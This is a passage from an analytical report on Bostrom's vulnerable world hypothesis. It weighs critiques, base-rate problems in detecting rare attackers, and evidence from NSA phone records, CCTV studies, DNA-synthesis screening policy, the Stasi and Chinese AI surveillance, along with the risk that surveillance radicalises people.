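The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is growing more vulnerable to small groups. He had yet to see a data series for guns, germs, computer hacking or the like showing that they let small groups do ever more damage, as many people in technology say. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also cites Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg estimates that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and says that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

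This is good evidence against a steady rise in individual power, but weaker evidence against the sudden jump that a black ball would bring. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy insisted the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well. Without the new physics, nobody had reason to expect that two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city.

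Nielsen also sketches a planet where such a surprise could be fatal. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could make a little oxygen and a hot spark, and the burning magnesium would split the carbon dioxide, giving the fire more oxygen as it spread. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, but the example doesn't need to be exact to show that a world can be vulnerable despite a long safe record.

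For contrast, he defines a *Friendly World Hypothesis*, which says it is extremely unlikely that technology will ever make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as limited as they are now. Positions in between are possible. Nielsen held the friendly view for most of his life, and he thinks many technology enthusiasts assume it without arguing for it.

He doubts that anyone can test either hypothesis in the usual way. Both concern all possible future technologies, and even a disaster would not show that disaster had been nearly inevitable. This is a problem for both Bostrom and his critics, because if the strength of the case for surveillance depends on a probability that nobody can measure, people will mostly judge it by temperament and training.

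Hanson also cites the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law". Policies designed around extreme and unlikely scenarios may turn out badly, and there are also extreme scenarios in which strong governance ruins everything. He thinks anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should look equally hard for new harms. He would still make it a priority to improve governance, so that people can have more of its benefits with fewer of its harms.

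Catherine Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, starts from motives instead. Few people want a global catastrophe. Some of those who would cause one want something else, such as a political concession, and a government can sometimes bargain with them. Far fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and Brewer expects them to be less capable and less well connected.

Brewer's point is strong for technologies that are moderately hard to use, but much weaker for truly easy ones, which don't require competence or connections. Brewer also argues that even a benevolent, effective, democratic and global surveillance system would have serious drawbacks, and that relying on it could leave people unprepared if it failed.

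### More technology as the remedy

Some defenders of open-ended progress disagree with Bostrom and think the remedy is more and faster invention. Most dangerous inventions have some antidote, they argue, such as cheap vaccines and better masks for engineered pathogens. If society invents more things at once, the antidote is more likely to exist by the time the danger does, and inventing them faster shortens any gap between the two.

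A small calculation suggests that drawing several balls at once helps only a little. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote to it. If society draws them one at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If it draws ten at a time, the two may come out together, but the chance that the black ball comes out first falls only to about 45%. To lower that chance to 25%, society would have to draw half the urn at once.

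Faster invention is more promising. If it cuts the wait for an antidote from ten years to five, and the yearly chance of an attack stays the same, the chance of an attack during the wait roughly halves. But some protections, such as passing laws and vaccinating people, do not speed up along with invention.

Neither breadth nor speed helps if no antidote exists, and Bostrom thinks there may be none for nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, gives a related reason for pessimism. Defence would be a complete answer only if it worked against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, which would be hard to achieve.

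Better foresight would also weaken the case for a general remedy. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. A society with a good map could guard a few areas closely and leave the rest alone. But the map would be just as useful to someone looking for a weapon.

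### Harmless inventions that add up

David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that a civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball. As technologies come to depend on one another, the failure of one part can bring down the rest. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part *i* fails with probability F*i*, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F1)(1 − F2) … (1 − FN)

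If 100 parts each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. Companies often don't know which parts they share. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it.

Manheim hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the chance of a shock big enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty. He acknowledges that this assumes, among other things, that engineers will go on favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming or transport. Computer networks are an exception, because their designers built them to survive the failures they expected.

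If Manheim is even partly right, surveillance is a general remedy only against deliberate harm, because preventive policing cannot stop a supply chain from failing. He recommends investing in resilience and thinking more about what happens when each new technology fails. A worldwide surveillance system might add to the fragility, since one software fault could leave every police force that relied on it unable to monitor anyone.

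### Who would hold the key?

Surveillance could also raise the risk it is supposed to lower. Rulers who must never lose control have reasons to crush dissent, hold back inventions that might shift power to others, and keep the most destructive weapons for themselves. Bostrom concedes some of this in his notes, where he says that either of his remedies could in theory leave civilisation more vulnerable, and that rulers with an automated police force might be free to kill large parts of their populations.

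Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are wary of anyone who claims to act for "humanity", because in practice some particular group decides what humanity needs, and past campaigns in the name of civilisation have a violent record. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is only a condition that makes future harm possible. Governments have traditionally claimed emergency powers against threats. If they claim the same powers against risks, the emergency never has to end, because some harm is always possible.

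They cite Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic example of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking can lead. "Uncritical" is a little unfair, since Bostrom lists despotism, conformity and the permanent capture of a world government among the possible results. But one of his remarks supports their main fear, that a global security elite would end up defending the existing international hierarchy. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if a single superpower became dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency. People in other countries might survive because of the plan without having had any say in the rules.

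## Whether surveillance can catch a very rare attacker

Bostrom's case for preventive policing assumes that close surveillance would find the attackers. The main difficulty is that they are so rare. On Bostrom's figure, their *base rate*, meaning their share of the population under surveillance, is one in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide.

Suppose a detector flags 99% of attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people. It catches 7,920 attackers and misses 80. It also flags about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every attacker it catches. As a formula:

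innocents flagged per attacker caught ≈ false-alarm rate ÷ (base rate × share of attackers caught)

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds tiny, but it is a thousand times higher than the base rate.

Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. To meet even that standard, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Bostrom also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city, which gives nearly the same ratio. The operators could lower the false-alarm rate by flagging only the most suspicious people, but they would miss more attackers.

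The 80 attackers who get through may be a bigger problem than the false alarms, especially if a single one could kill billions. They are also likely to be the more careful and competent attackers, who are the hardest to spot.

The ratio of false alarms to real attackers gets worse if the detector looks for preparations rather than for dangerous people. Perhaps only one in a hundred of the 8,000 is preparing an attack this year. The base rate would then be one in a hundred million, and the same detector would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each attacker it caught.

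### What changes the sum

Bostrom suggests that people flagged on weak grounds might lose access to dangerous equipment rather than go to prison. The authorities could also check them again. If the second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, it clears all but 8,000 of the 8 million innocent people who were flagged and still flags 7,841 of the attackers, so nearly half of the remaining suspects are guilty.

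In practice, two checks are rarely independent. Both may flag an innocent chemist who buys odd materials and works at night. If the second check wrongly confirms a tenth of the innocent people flagged by the first, 800,000 of them remain under suspicion, or about a hundred per attacker.

Requiring two checks to agree also raises the number of missed attackers from 80 to 159. Repeated checks miss fewer attackers if any single alarm triggers a response, but they help only if the attack takes time to prepare and the preparations are visible. If an attacker needs a year, and each monthly check has a 50% chance of detecting the preparations, only about one attacker in 4,000 escapes notice. If the attacker needs three months, one in eight does. But frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags a random 0.1% of people every day would flag almost a third of the population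 at least once a year.

Whether a society could afford this depends on how much work each alarm causes. A daily check of eight billion people at that rate produces 8 million false alarms a day. At five minutes per alarm, as in the earlier costing of the panopticon, reviewing them would take about 135,000 full-time officers, which the world could easily pay for. If each alarm needs a 40-hour investigation, it would take about 65 million officers. The smaller number is enough only if an officer can tell a hobbyist from a murderer in five minutes.

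Software can do much of the first review. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel compared it to a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets an officer open only the bags that make it bark. He pointed out that people can measure a program's false-alarm rate and argue about whether it is too high, which is hard to do with individual officers' hunches. He also described how police might look for someone who has robbed three banks. Traditionally, they would collect the records of every phone near each bank, covering tens of thousands of people, and search for a number that appears in all three sets. Cryptographic methods can now produce the one or two matching names without revealing the rest.

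The bank example works well because three independent clues together rule out almost everybody. But the police have those clues only because the robber has already struck three times. Before a first attack, they have to guess what the clues will be.

### Phone records and data mining

From late 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when, and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could search the records only by starting from a number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. They could then trace that number's contacts, those people's contacts, and one step further. If every phone had 100 contacts, a single search could reach a million numbers.

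The best evidence on whether this helped is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board, an independent bipartisan agency, received classified briefings and examined twelve "success stories" the government had put forward. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

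In five of the twelve cases, the records only helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In six others, they added little or nothing to what the FBI had learned in other ways. The remaining case was the only one in seven years where the programme arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, though the FBI had investigated him once before. A court convicted him of sending money to the Somali group Al Shabaab, but prosecutors never charged him with planning an attack.

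Some officials defended the programme by comparing it to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if no burglar has come yet. The Board replied that there had already been attempted attacks on the New York subway, on an airliner on Christmas Day, and in Times Square, and that the programme gave no warning of them.

This is strong evidence that one very large database added little to targeted surveillance, but weaker evidence against the kind of system Bostrom has in mind. The NSA did not scan the whole population for suspicious behaviour, and phone records reveal little about what a person is building in a garage. The report also describes surveillance that worked. Investigators discovered the subway plot by monitoring email. In another case, the NSA was watching a known extremist in Yemen, and investigators worked outwards from that suspect to find a group in the early stages of planning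 to bomb the New York Stock Exchange.

*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) argues that investigators should nearly always follow links from known suspects rather than search everybody's data for patterns that predict terrorism. (Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer who specialised in this sort of data analysis, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.) Pattern searches work for credit card fraud because banks have many thousands of past cases to learn from each year. Terrorist attacks are too rare and too different from one another to supply such patterns. Searching for anything unusual does not solve this, because terrorists can try to act normally and many innocent people are unusual.

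Companies have plenty of marketing data, yet more than 90% of the people they pick out as likely customers do not respond. These mistakes hardly matter, because each wastes only a dollar and a moment of somebody's time. For terrorism, Jonas and Harper cite a calculation in which a 99% accurate system searches nearly 300 million Americans for the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001. It flags about 3 million people, or more than 150,000 for each hijacker.

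Jonas and Harper also describe a real attempt by Hank Asher, who owned a data company. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, he wrote a program to pick out potential terrorists in the United States, partly by religion and ethnicity. His final list of 1,200 people included five of the hijackers. They regard the list as essentially useless, which seems a little harsh. It had roughly 240 innocent people per hijacker, not far from the ratio Bostrom expects a terrified public to accept, and a person on it was tens of thousands of times more likely to be a hijacker than a random American. But Asher made the list after the attacks, when he knew what kind of people to look for, and it still left out 14 of the 19 hijackers.

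The leads the authorities already had would probably have been more useful. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, held a US visa, but it did not tell the FBI for a long time. In August 2001 the FBI assigned one agent to find him, with 30 days to open a case. Another future hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had lived with al-Mihdhar in San Diego and was listed in the local phone book. The Oversight Board blamed the failure on agencies not sharing information, and noted that the government could have traced al-Mihdhar's calls without collecting everyone's records.

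Taipale (2007) disputed the case against data mining in testimony to the US Senate, arguing that counterterrorism needs predictive tools and that good design can keep them under familiar forms of oversight. Jonas and Harper's argument is weaker for attacks that require distinctive physical steps, since investigators don't need a hundred past examples to recognise that a private individual with several kilograms of plutonium should be investigated. Their argument is strongest when the preparations look like ordinary life, and an attacker with no accomplices and no record also leaves investigators no known suspect to start from.

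### Cameras and ordinary crime

Researchers have much better data on surveillance and ordinary crime. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, combined 40 years of research on security cameras. Their 76 studies compared changes in crime in places that had cameras with changes in similar places that did not. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015), a guide for British police that its editors updated in 2021, sets out the main results:

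| Setting or type of crime | Effect of cameras |
|---|---|
| All crime | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 12% lower |
| Drug crime | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime and property crime | 14% lower |
| Town and city centres | no significant effect |
| Violent crime | no significant effect |

Cameras reduced crime by 15% when someone watched the footage live and could respond, but otherwise had no significant effect. Crime fell most, by 34%, where cameras were combined with measures such as better lighting and fences. A 2020 follow-up, listed in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's comparison of such reviews, found the largest reductions where security personnel ran the cameras.

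Reviewers disagree about how much to trust these numbers. The College of Policing thinks the review was systematic enough to rule out most forms of bias, but the research organisation 3ie gives Piza and colleagues its "low" confidence rating. Even if the numbers are right, the effects are far too small to solve the problem that worries Bostrom. In the earlier example of a million people able to cause ruin, a 13% cut in attacks would lengthen the median time to ruin from seven years to eight.

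Surveillance may work better against a catastrophe than against car theft. Town councils put up cameras to discourage car thieves, and no council has spent anything close to $140 per person per year on following every resident. A serious attempt to prevent mass murder would have far more money and attention. The police would also have more chances to stop an attack that takes months to prepare than a theft that takes two minutes.

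In other ways, catastrophe is harder to prevent through surveillance than ordinary crime. Cameras probably reduce crime partly by making people afraid of getting caught, and that fear has little effect on the apocalyptic residual. Preventing a third of attacks, which would be a good result against car theft in a city, would gain a civilisation very little time if any one attack could destroy it. Cameras that fail to prevent a theft may also help the police find the thief, but finding an attacker would be of little use after civilisation had ended.

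A society would have to intercept about 3,000 attempts in a row to be 95% confident that it had reached the 99.9% interception rate discussed earlier. Real attacks cannot provide that evidence, because a society that faces thousands of attempts is already in desperate trouble. Staged attempts could provide some of it, but a volunteer who pretends to plan mass murder may not behave much like someone who means it.

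### Watching a service instead of a population

A *chokepoint control* monitors a material, machine or service that an attacker needs, instead of monitoring the whole population. Governments already control plutonium this way. The next table compares the results of applying the same detector to everyone and to the million customers of a hypothetical laboratory service.

| Who the detector checks | Attackers present | Innocents flagged | Innocents per attacker caught |
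|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people | 8,000 | 8 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 million customers, attackers as common as elsewhere | 1 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 million customers, attackers ten times as common | 10 | 1,000 | about 100 |

Monitoring a smaller group reduces the number of false alarms from 8 million to 1,000, so a modest office could investigate each one properly. But the ratio improves only if attackers are more common among the customers than in the general population. This is plausible if nobody can carry out the attack without the service, because every serious attacker would then have to become a customer.

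Mistakes also do less harm to innocent people. The company can call a flagged customer and ask what the order is for, and the worst likely outcome for an honest biologist is a delay. Most people never use the service, so they are not surveilled.

Chokepoints are easier to test, too. An auditor can place realistic orders, count how many get through, and repeat the exercise every year.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

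The most developed example outside the nuclear field is the screening of synthetic DNA. Biologists often order DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens checks whether the order matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer is a genuine researcher. Many companies already do this voluntarily under a shared industry protocol. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from an American think tank, reports that free screening software has helped the practice spread, and that many in the industry want the government to make it compulsory.

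American policy on screening DNA orders has moved slowly and sometimes backwards. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and, after an executive order in 2023, moved to make screening a condition of research funding. According to ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the resulting rule required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework.

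In May 2025 a new executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In June 2026, more than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House to ask whether they had. That month, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, a year and a half after the order. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article based on *Science*'s reporting, says federally funded researchers will have to buy from officially approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the enforcement agency would have enough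 money. Other experts told *Science* that the policy does not cover privately funded buyers, other countries, or machines that laboratories already own.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close the gap for private buyers by passing legislation that has already been drafted. Earlier in 2026, the newsletter The Counterfactual noted that no country had a law requiring DNA companies to screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American conditions for market access could still spread screening to foreign suppliers through economic incentives, without a treaty.

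Recent tests of the software are fairly encouraging. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four screening programs against AI-modified versions of dangerous proteins. Two already detected them robustly, and the other two improved after upgrades. But the software can't protect anyone if a supplier doesn't use it, so audits have to cover the suppliers as well as the software.

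Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out goals of this kind for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If 80% screened, and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would fail much less often, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find.

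An interception rate of 72% is far below 99.9%, but it would still cut the risk from this route by a factor of about 3.6, and other measures could multiply the effect. Many attackers would also give up after a refusal, and others might attract police attention. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

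### When the ingredients are everywhere

A chokepoint control depends on an attacker needing something scarce. Against easy nukes, the police would have to screen everyone who buys a window.

Chokepoints can also disappear as technology improves. Laboratories once had to order long pieces of DNA from a company, but they can now buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Other ways of altering an organism do not require synthetic DNA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that regulators lack the awareness and enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall. The same can happen in computing, where a company can monitor the users of an AI model only while they cannot run it themselves.

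Governments can try to preserve a chokepoint. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that machines would not be sold to just anyone. That would restrict laboratories' freedom and centralise an industry, but it would not require watching the public. Every country with a capable industry would have to do the same because, as Bostrom notes, attackers can go wherever the rules are laxest.

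A chokepoint that lasts only ten years may still be valuable if people use the time to develop vaccines or other defences. If the chokepoint disappears before those defences are ready, the police no longer have a customer list to check and must again look for one person in a million.

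## What surveillance and central power do to people, and to the risk itself

A police force looking for one person in a million has to watch the other 999,999, so nearly all the effects of surveillance fall on people who would never attack anyone. According to premise 4, close control ends their autonomy. Critics add that it may raise the risk it is meant to lower. Four possible effects need separate evidence: people censor themselves, they trust one another less, rulers become harder to oppose, and the system creates new ways for a catastrophe to happen.

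### Self-censorship

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, and millions of people learned how much of the internet the agency could monitor. In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) treated the news as a natural experiment. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism in its social media monitoring, and tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Reading them was legal. If the disclosures frightened readers, views should have dropped suddenly in June 2013.

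Views fell by over 30%, but surveillance probably explains only part of this. The article on Hamas had huge spikes during the Gaza wars of November 2012 and July 2014, and without it the drop was just under 25%. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% that month, which leaves about ten percentage points to attribute to the disclosures. Penney found no significant fall in views of articles on security agencies, which probably attract similar readers but give them less to worry about.

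It is less clear whether the effect lasted. When the Hamas article is excluded, the trend turns from a monthly gain of about 41,000 views to a monthly loss of about 26,000, but when it is included, the trend does not change significantly. Excluding it is reasonable, since war drove its readership, but I would not claim a permanent change when the result depends on leaving out one article of 48. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the drop.

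Other studies that Penney reviews found smaller effects. Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the disclosures. Bing users changed their privacy habits at once, but the changes "faded quickly". An experiment on the risk of embarrassing exposure online found little sign of a chilling effect.

Together, this evidence suggests a real but moderate effect. It came from news alone, without anybody being punished for reading an encyclopedia. People wearing cameras around their necks would presumably be much more careful. The effect also goes beyond privacy, because voters who avoid reading about terrorism have a less informed say in the rules against it.

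### Trust

Unlike Wikipedia's readers, who worried about a distant agency, East Germans had to worry about their friends. In the 1980s the Stasi, the East German secret police, ran about 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84% of the population. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on people they knew. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) studied how this affected people after the regime had gone.

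The Stasi may have recruited most heavily in places that were already unusual, so simply comparing counties with many and few informers could mislead. Lichter and colleagues instead compare similar neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. The government in Berlin decided almost everything centrally, but each Stasi district office chose how to watch its own territory, so these neighbours could have quite different numbers of informers. The study uses only the part of that difference predicted by informer numbers elsewhere in each district.

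In the 2019 version of the paper, Lichter and colleagues follow people according to where they lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they moved later. They estimate the effect of one standard deviation more informers, which is about one extra informer for every 700 residents:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Monthly income | 84 euros lower |
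| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

People from more heavily watched counties were also less likely to become self-employed and less engaged in politics. The surveys measured trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi closed, so ending surveillance does not quickly undo the damage.

A tenth of a standard deviation is a small change, but the study compares heavy surveillance with somewhat lighter surveillance, and everyone in it had lived under the Stasi. It also cannot fully separate the watching from what the Stasi did with the information, such as keeping students out of university and punishing dissidents' relatives. A camera does not betray a friendship, so Bostrom's panopticon might do less harm to trust between neighbours. (His version in which random citizens judge suspicious clips comes a little closer to informing, although the clips are anonymous.)

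Lower trust could also make attackers harder to catch. The FBI hunted Kaczynski for more than 15 years and found him only after his brother David recognised the ideas in the published manifesto and came forward. People who distrust the police, or who fear what will happen to the rest of the family, have less reason to report a relative.

### Stronger rulers

The best evidence on whether modern surveillance protects a regime comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with records of local police purchases. According to ScienceBlog, the data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts.

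After unrest, the local police bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. They later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

It is harder to show that the software reduced later protest, because police buy it where they already expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore use the weather, which affects whether people protest but not how much software the police already own. Weather that usually favours unrest led to less of it where police had built up more facial recognition. AI bought by other parts of government made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from the policing tools rather than general wealth or modernity.

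The unrest data come from news reports, so they would miss protests that the authorities kept out of the news. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability, but they do find that repression helps the technology improve and spread. Within two years of a first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and was three times as likely to start exporting.

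Iran is a more violent case. Arnet (2026), in *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress*, writes that its government spent 15 years building digital censorship and surveillance with support from Chinese companies, then used face recognition, internet blackouts and AI to crush protests, and that at least 7,000 people died. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), based on more than 75 interviews, describes how the authorities have detained thousands of people since the protests of January 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel. Investigators summoned a 21-year-old engineering student, already jailed once for filming protests, and accused him of taking part in a killing. Intelligence officers threatened to arrest the mother of Zahra, a 23-year-old living in Istanbul, over Zahra's Instagram posts. Many Iranians told Reuters that people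 tempted to protest are paralysed with fear.

Most of these methods, such as interrogation, forced confessions and threats against relatives, are old. Digital tools extend their reach, in Zahra's case to someone who had already left the country. But the system Arnet describes did not stop tens of thousands of people from protesting. Bostrom's argument requires surveillance that stops an attacker *before* the act, whereas a ruler can frighten people effectively by identifying them afterwards. The same system could therefore be very effective at repression and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

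*From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems, including American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and policing platforms in China and Russia. It found features that enable repression in democracies and autocracies alike, though in different combinations. Its researchers had expected these features to vary significantly between types of regime. In the systems studied, for example, police gained access to data that governments had collected for other purposes, and staff failed to follow rules that required human checks. Dividing a system among several organisations did not necessarily help, because it became unclear who was responsible for it. Six cases cannot show how often this happens, particularly since the researchers chose them as examples of surveillance, predictive policing or information control.

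The evidence shows that close control damages all three parts of autonomy, but not that it always destroys them. East Germans had very little say in the rules they lived under, whereas Americans after 2013 lost some privacy but could still vote, sue and campaign to change the law. I think people's say in the rules deserves the most protection, because they can use it to win back the other two parts.

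Some philosophers would object that this standard is too low. On the non-domination view, which Arnet sets out, a slave with a permissive master is still not free, because the master could become cruel at any time. On that view, even a surveillance system on standby takes away some freedom if only the operators' goodwill prevents abuse.

### Safety as a kind of freedom

Other people can also dominate us, or end our autonomy altogether by killing us in an attack. Someone who avoids a car park at night for fear of robbery has lost some freedom, and cameras that reduce crime there may restore it. If a gang controls a street, an effective police force bound by law can leave the residents freer, even on the non-domination view.

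Bostrom adds that if surveillance worked very well, states could rely less on harsh punishment, and people might do business or socialise in ways they now avoid because they do not trust strangers. In East Germany, surveillance had the opposite effect. Both effects are possible, because a system that catches only robbers gives honest people much less to fear than one that also reports their jokes.

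The evidence for these benefits is mostly indirect. The camera studies discussed earlier measured crime, not whether people went out more or spoke more freely. They also found no significant effect on violent crime, which probably restricts people's lives more than car theft does. Still, a fair account has to compare the freedom people lose to surveillance with the freedom they would otherwise lose to attackers and criminals. The balance could differ greatly between a quiet town and a city where terrorists can build nuclear weapons.

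### When surveillance makes new attackers

Ćirković disputes the assumption made so far that the number of attackers is fixed. He argues that people join the apocalyptic residual partly because of what others have done to them. He names his idea after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Later, at a secret military radio station, she receives a message from another planet warning humanity not to reply. By then she despises humanity, so she replies and invites an invasion.

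The *Ye Wenjie effect* is the claim that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which a government increases surveillance to stop attackers, drifts towards totalitarianism, and so creates more attackers, which seems to justify still more surveillance.

A small extension of Sotos's model shows when this would make things worse. Surveillance raises the interception rate from i₀ to i₁, but it also multiplies P, the yearly chance that an able person attacks, by some factor m. Then

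risk afterwards ÷ risk before = m × (1 − i₁) ÷ (1 − i₀)

Surveillance is harmful on balance when m is greater than (1 − i₀) ÷ (1 − i₁), that is, when it multiplies the number of attempts by more than it divides the share that get through.

The numbers in the following table are invented, but they show how a policy can begin well and then go too far.

| Who is watched | Attempts | Interception rate | Attacks that get through |
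|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Known suspects and buyers of dangerous supplies | 104 | 50% | 52 |
| Everyone's records | 120 | 60% | 48 |
| Everyone, all the time | 180 | 70% | 54 |

The last step raises the interception rate from 60% to 70% but lets more attacks through. The break-even value of m is 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.33, so the step is harmful if attempts rise above 160. Constant surveillance is still better than none in this example, so a government that compared it only with doing nothing would conclude that it worked.

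If the last step instead raised interception to 99.9%, attempts would have to increase 400-fold to cancel the gain. The Ye Wenjie effect is therefore a serious objection to mediocre surveillance but a much weaker one to the nearly perfect kind Bostrom has in mind. But a state would probably have to pass through the mediocre stage first, and might never get beyond it.

False alarms could raise P. The detector discussed earlier wrongly flags 8 million people worldwide. If their treatment by the police made one in 10,000 of them willing to destroy civilisation, that would add 800 people to Bostrom's 8,000, an increase of 10%. If it made one in 1,000 willing, the total would double to 16,000. The detector would still miss only about 160 of them, far fewer than the 8,000 who would go undetected without it. But if the detector caught only 40% of attackers, it would miss 9,600 of the 16,000, more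 than if there were no detector and no false alarms.

The formula also assumes that newly radicalised people are as easy to catch as the others. Ye Wenjie was not, because the state had recruited her for her talent and given her access to the transmitter. A panopticon would face a similar problem with its own officers. The earlier costing required 4.4 million of them, assuming one alert per wearer per month. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about four officers would too, and they would know how the system worked.

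If a society dismantles its surveillance, the interception rate falls immediately, but resentment may last for decades, as the loss of trust did in East Germany. For some years, the society could have more attackers than before and less chance of stopping them.

### How strong is the effect?

Nobody has measured this effect. Ćirković argues from a novel, offers no estimate, and calls for joint research by scholars of totalitarianism and scholars of technological risk. Even in the novel, people turn against humanity for other reasons. Ye Wenjie's main collaborator is an American billionaire who did so because of a radical form of environmentalism.

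The real cases in this report are also weak evidence for the effect. Kaczynski grew up in the United States and Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, so an apocalyptic outlook does not require a totalitarian state. Kaczynski did hate what he saw as society's growing control over the individual, which suggests that milder forms of control can feed such views, or at least help justify them. The Stasi study found that people withdrew from politics, and Beraja and colleagues found less protest. Neither study looked at whether a few people also became more violent.

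Surveillance could also lower P. A frightened population may produce fewer conspiracies, and a potential attacker who cannot find like-minded people may lose interest. It seems plausible to me that brutal repression makes some people more dangerous, but much less clear that ordinary surveillance does. There is currently no good way to choose a value for m.

### Rulers nobody can remove

Rulers can also cause a catastrophe themselves, so the fourth effect does not depend on radicalised individuals. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, follow Toby Ord in using "existential risk" to mean a threat to humanity's long-term potential, including extinction and a dystopia from which humanity never recovers. They argue that AI surveillance increases states' power over their citizens and could make such outcomes more likely. They do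 not try to estimate whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

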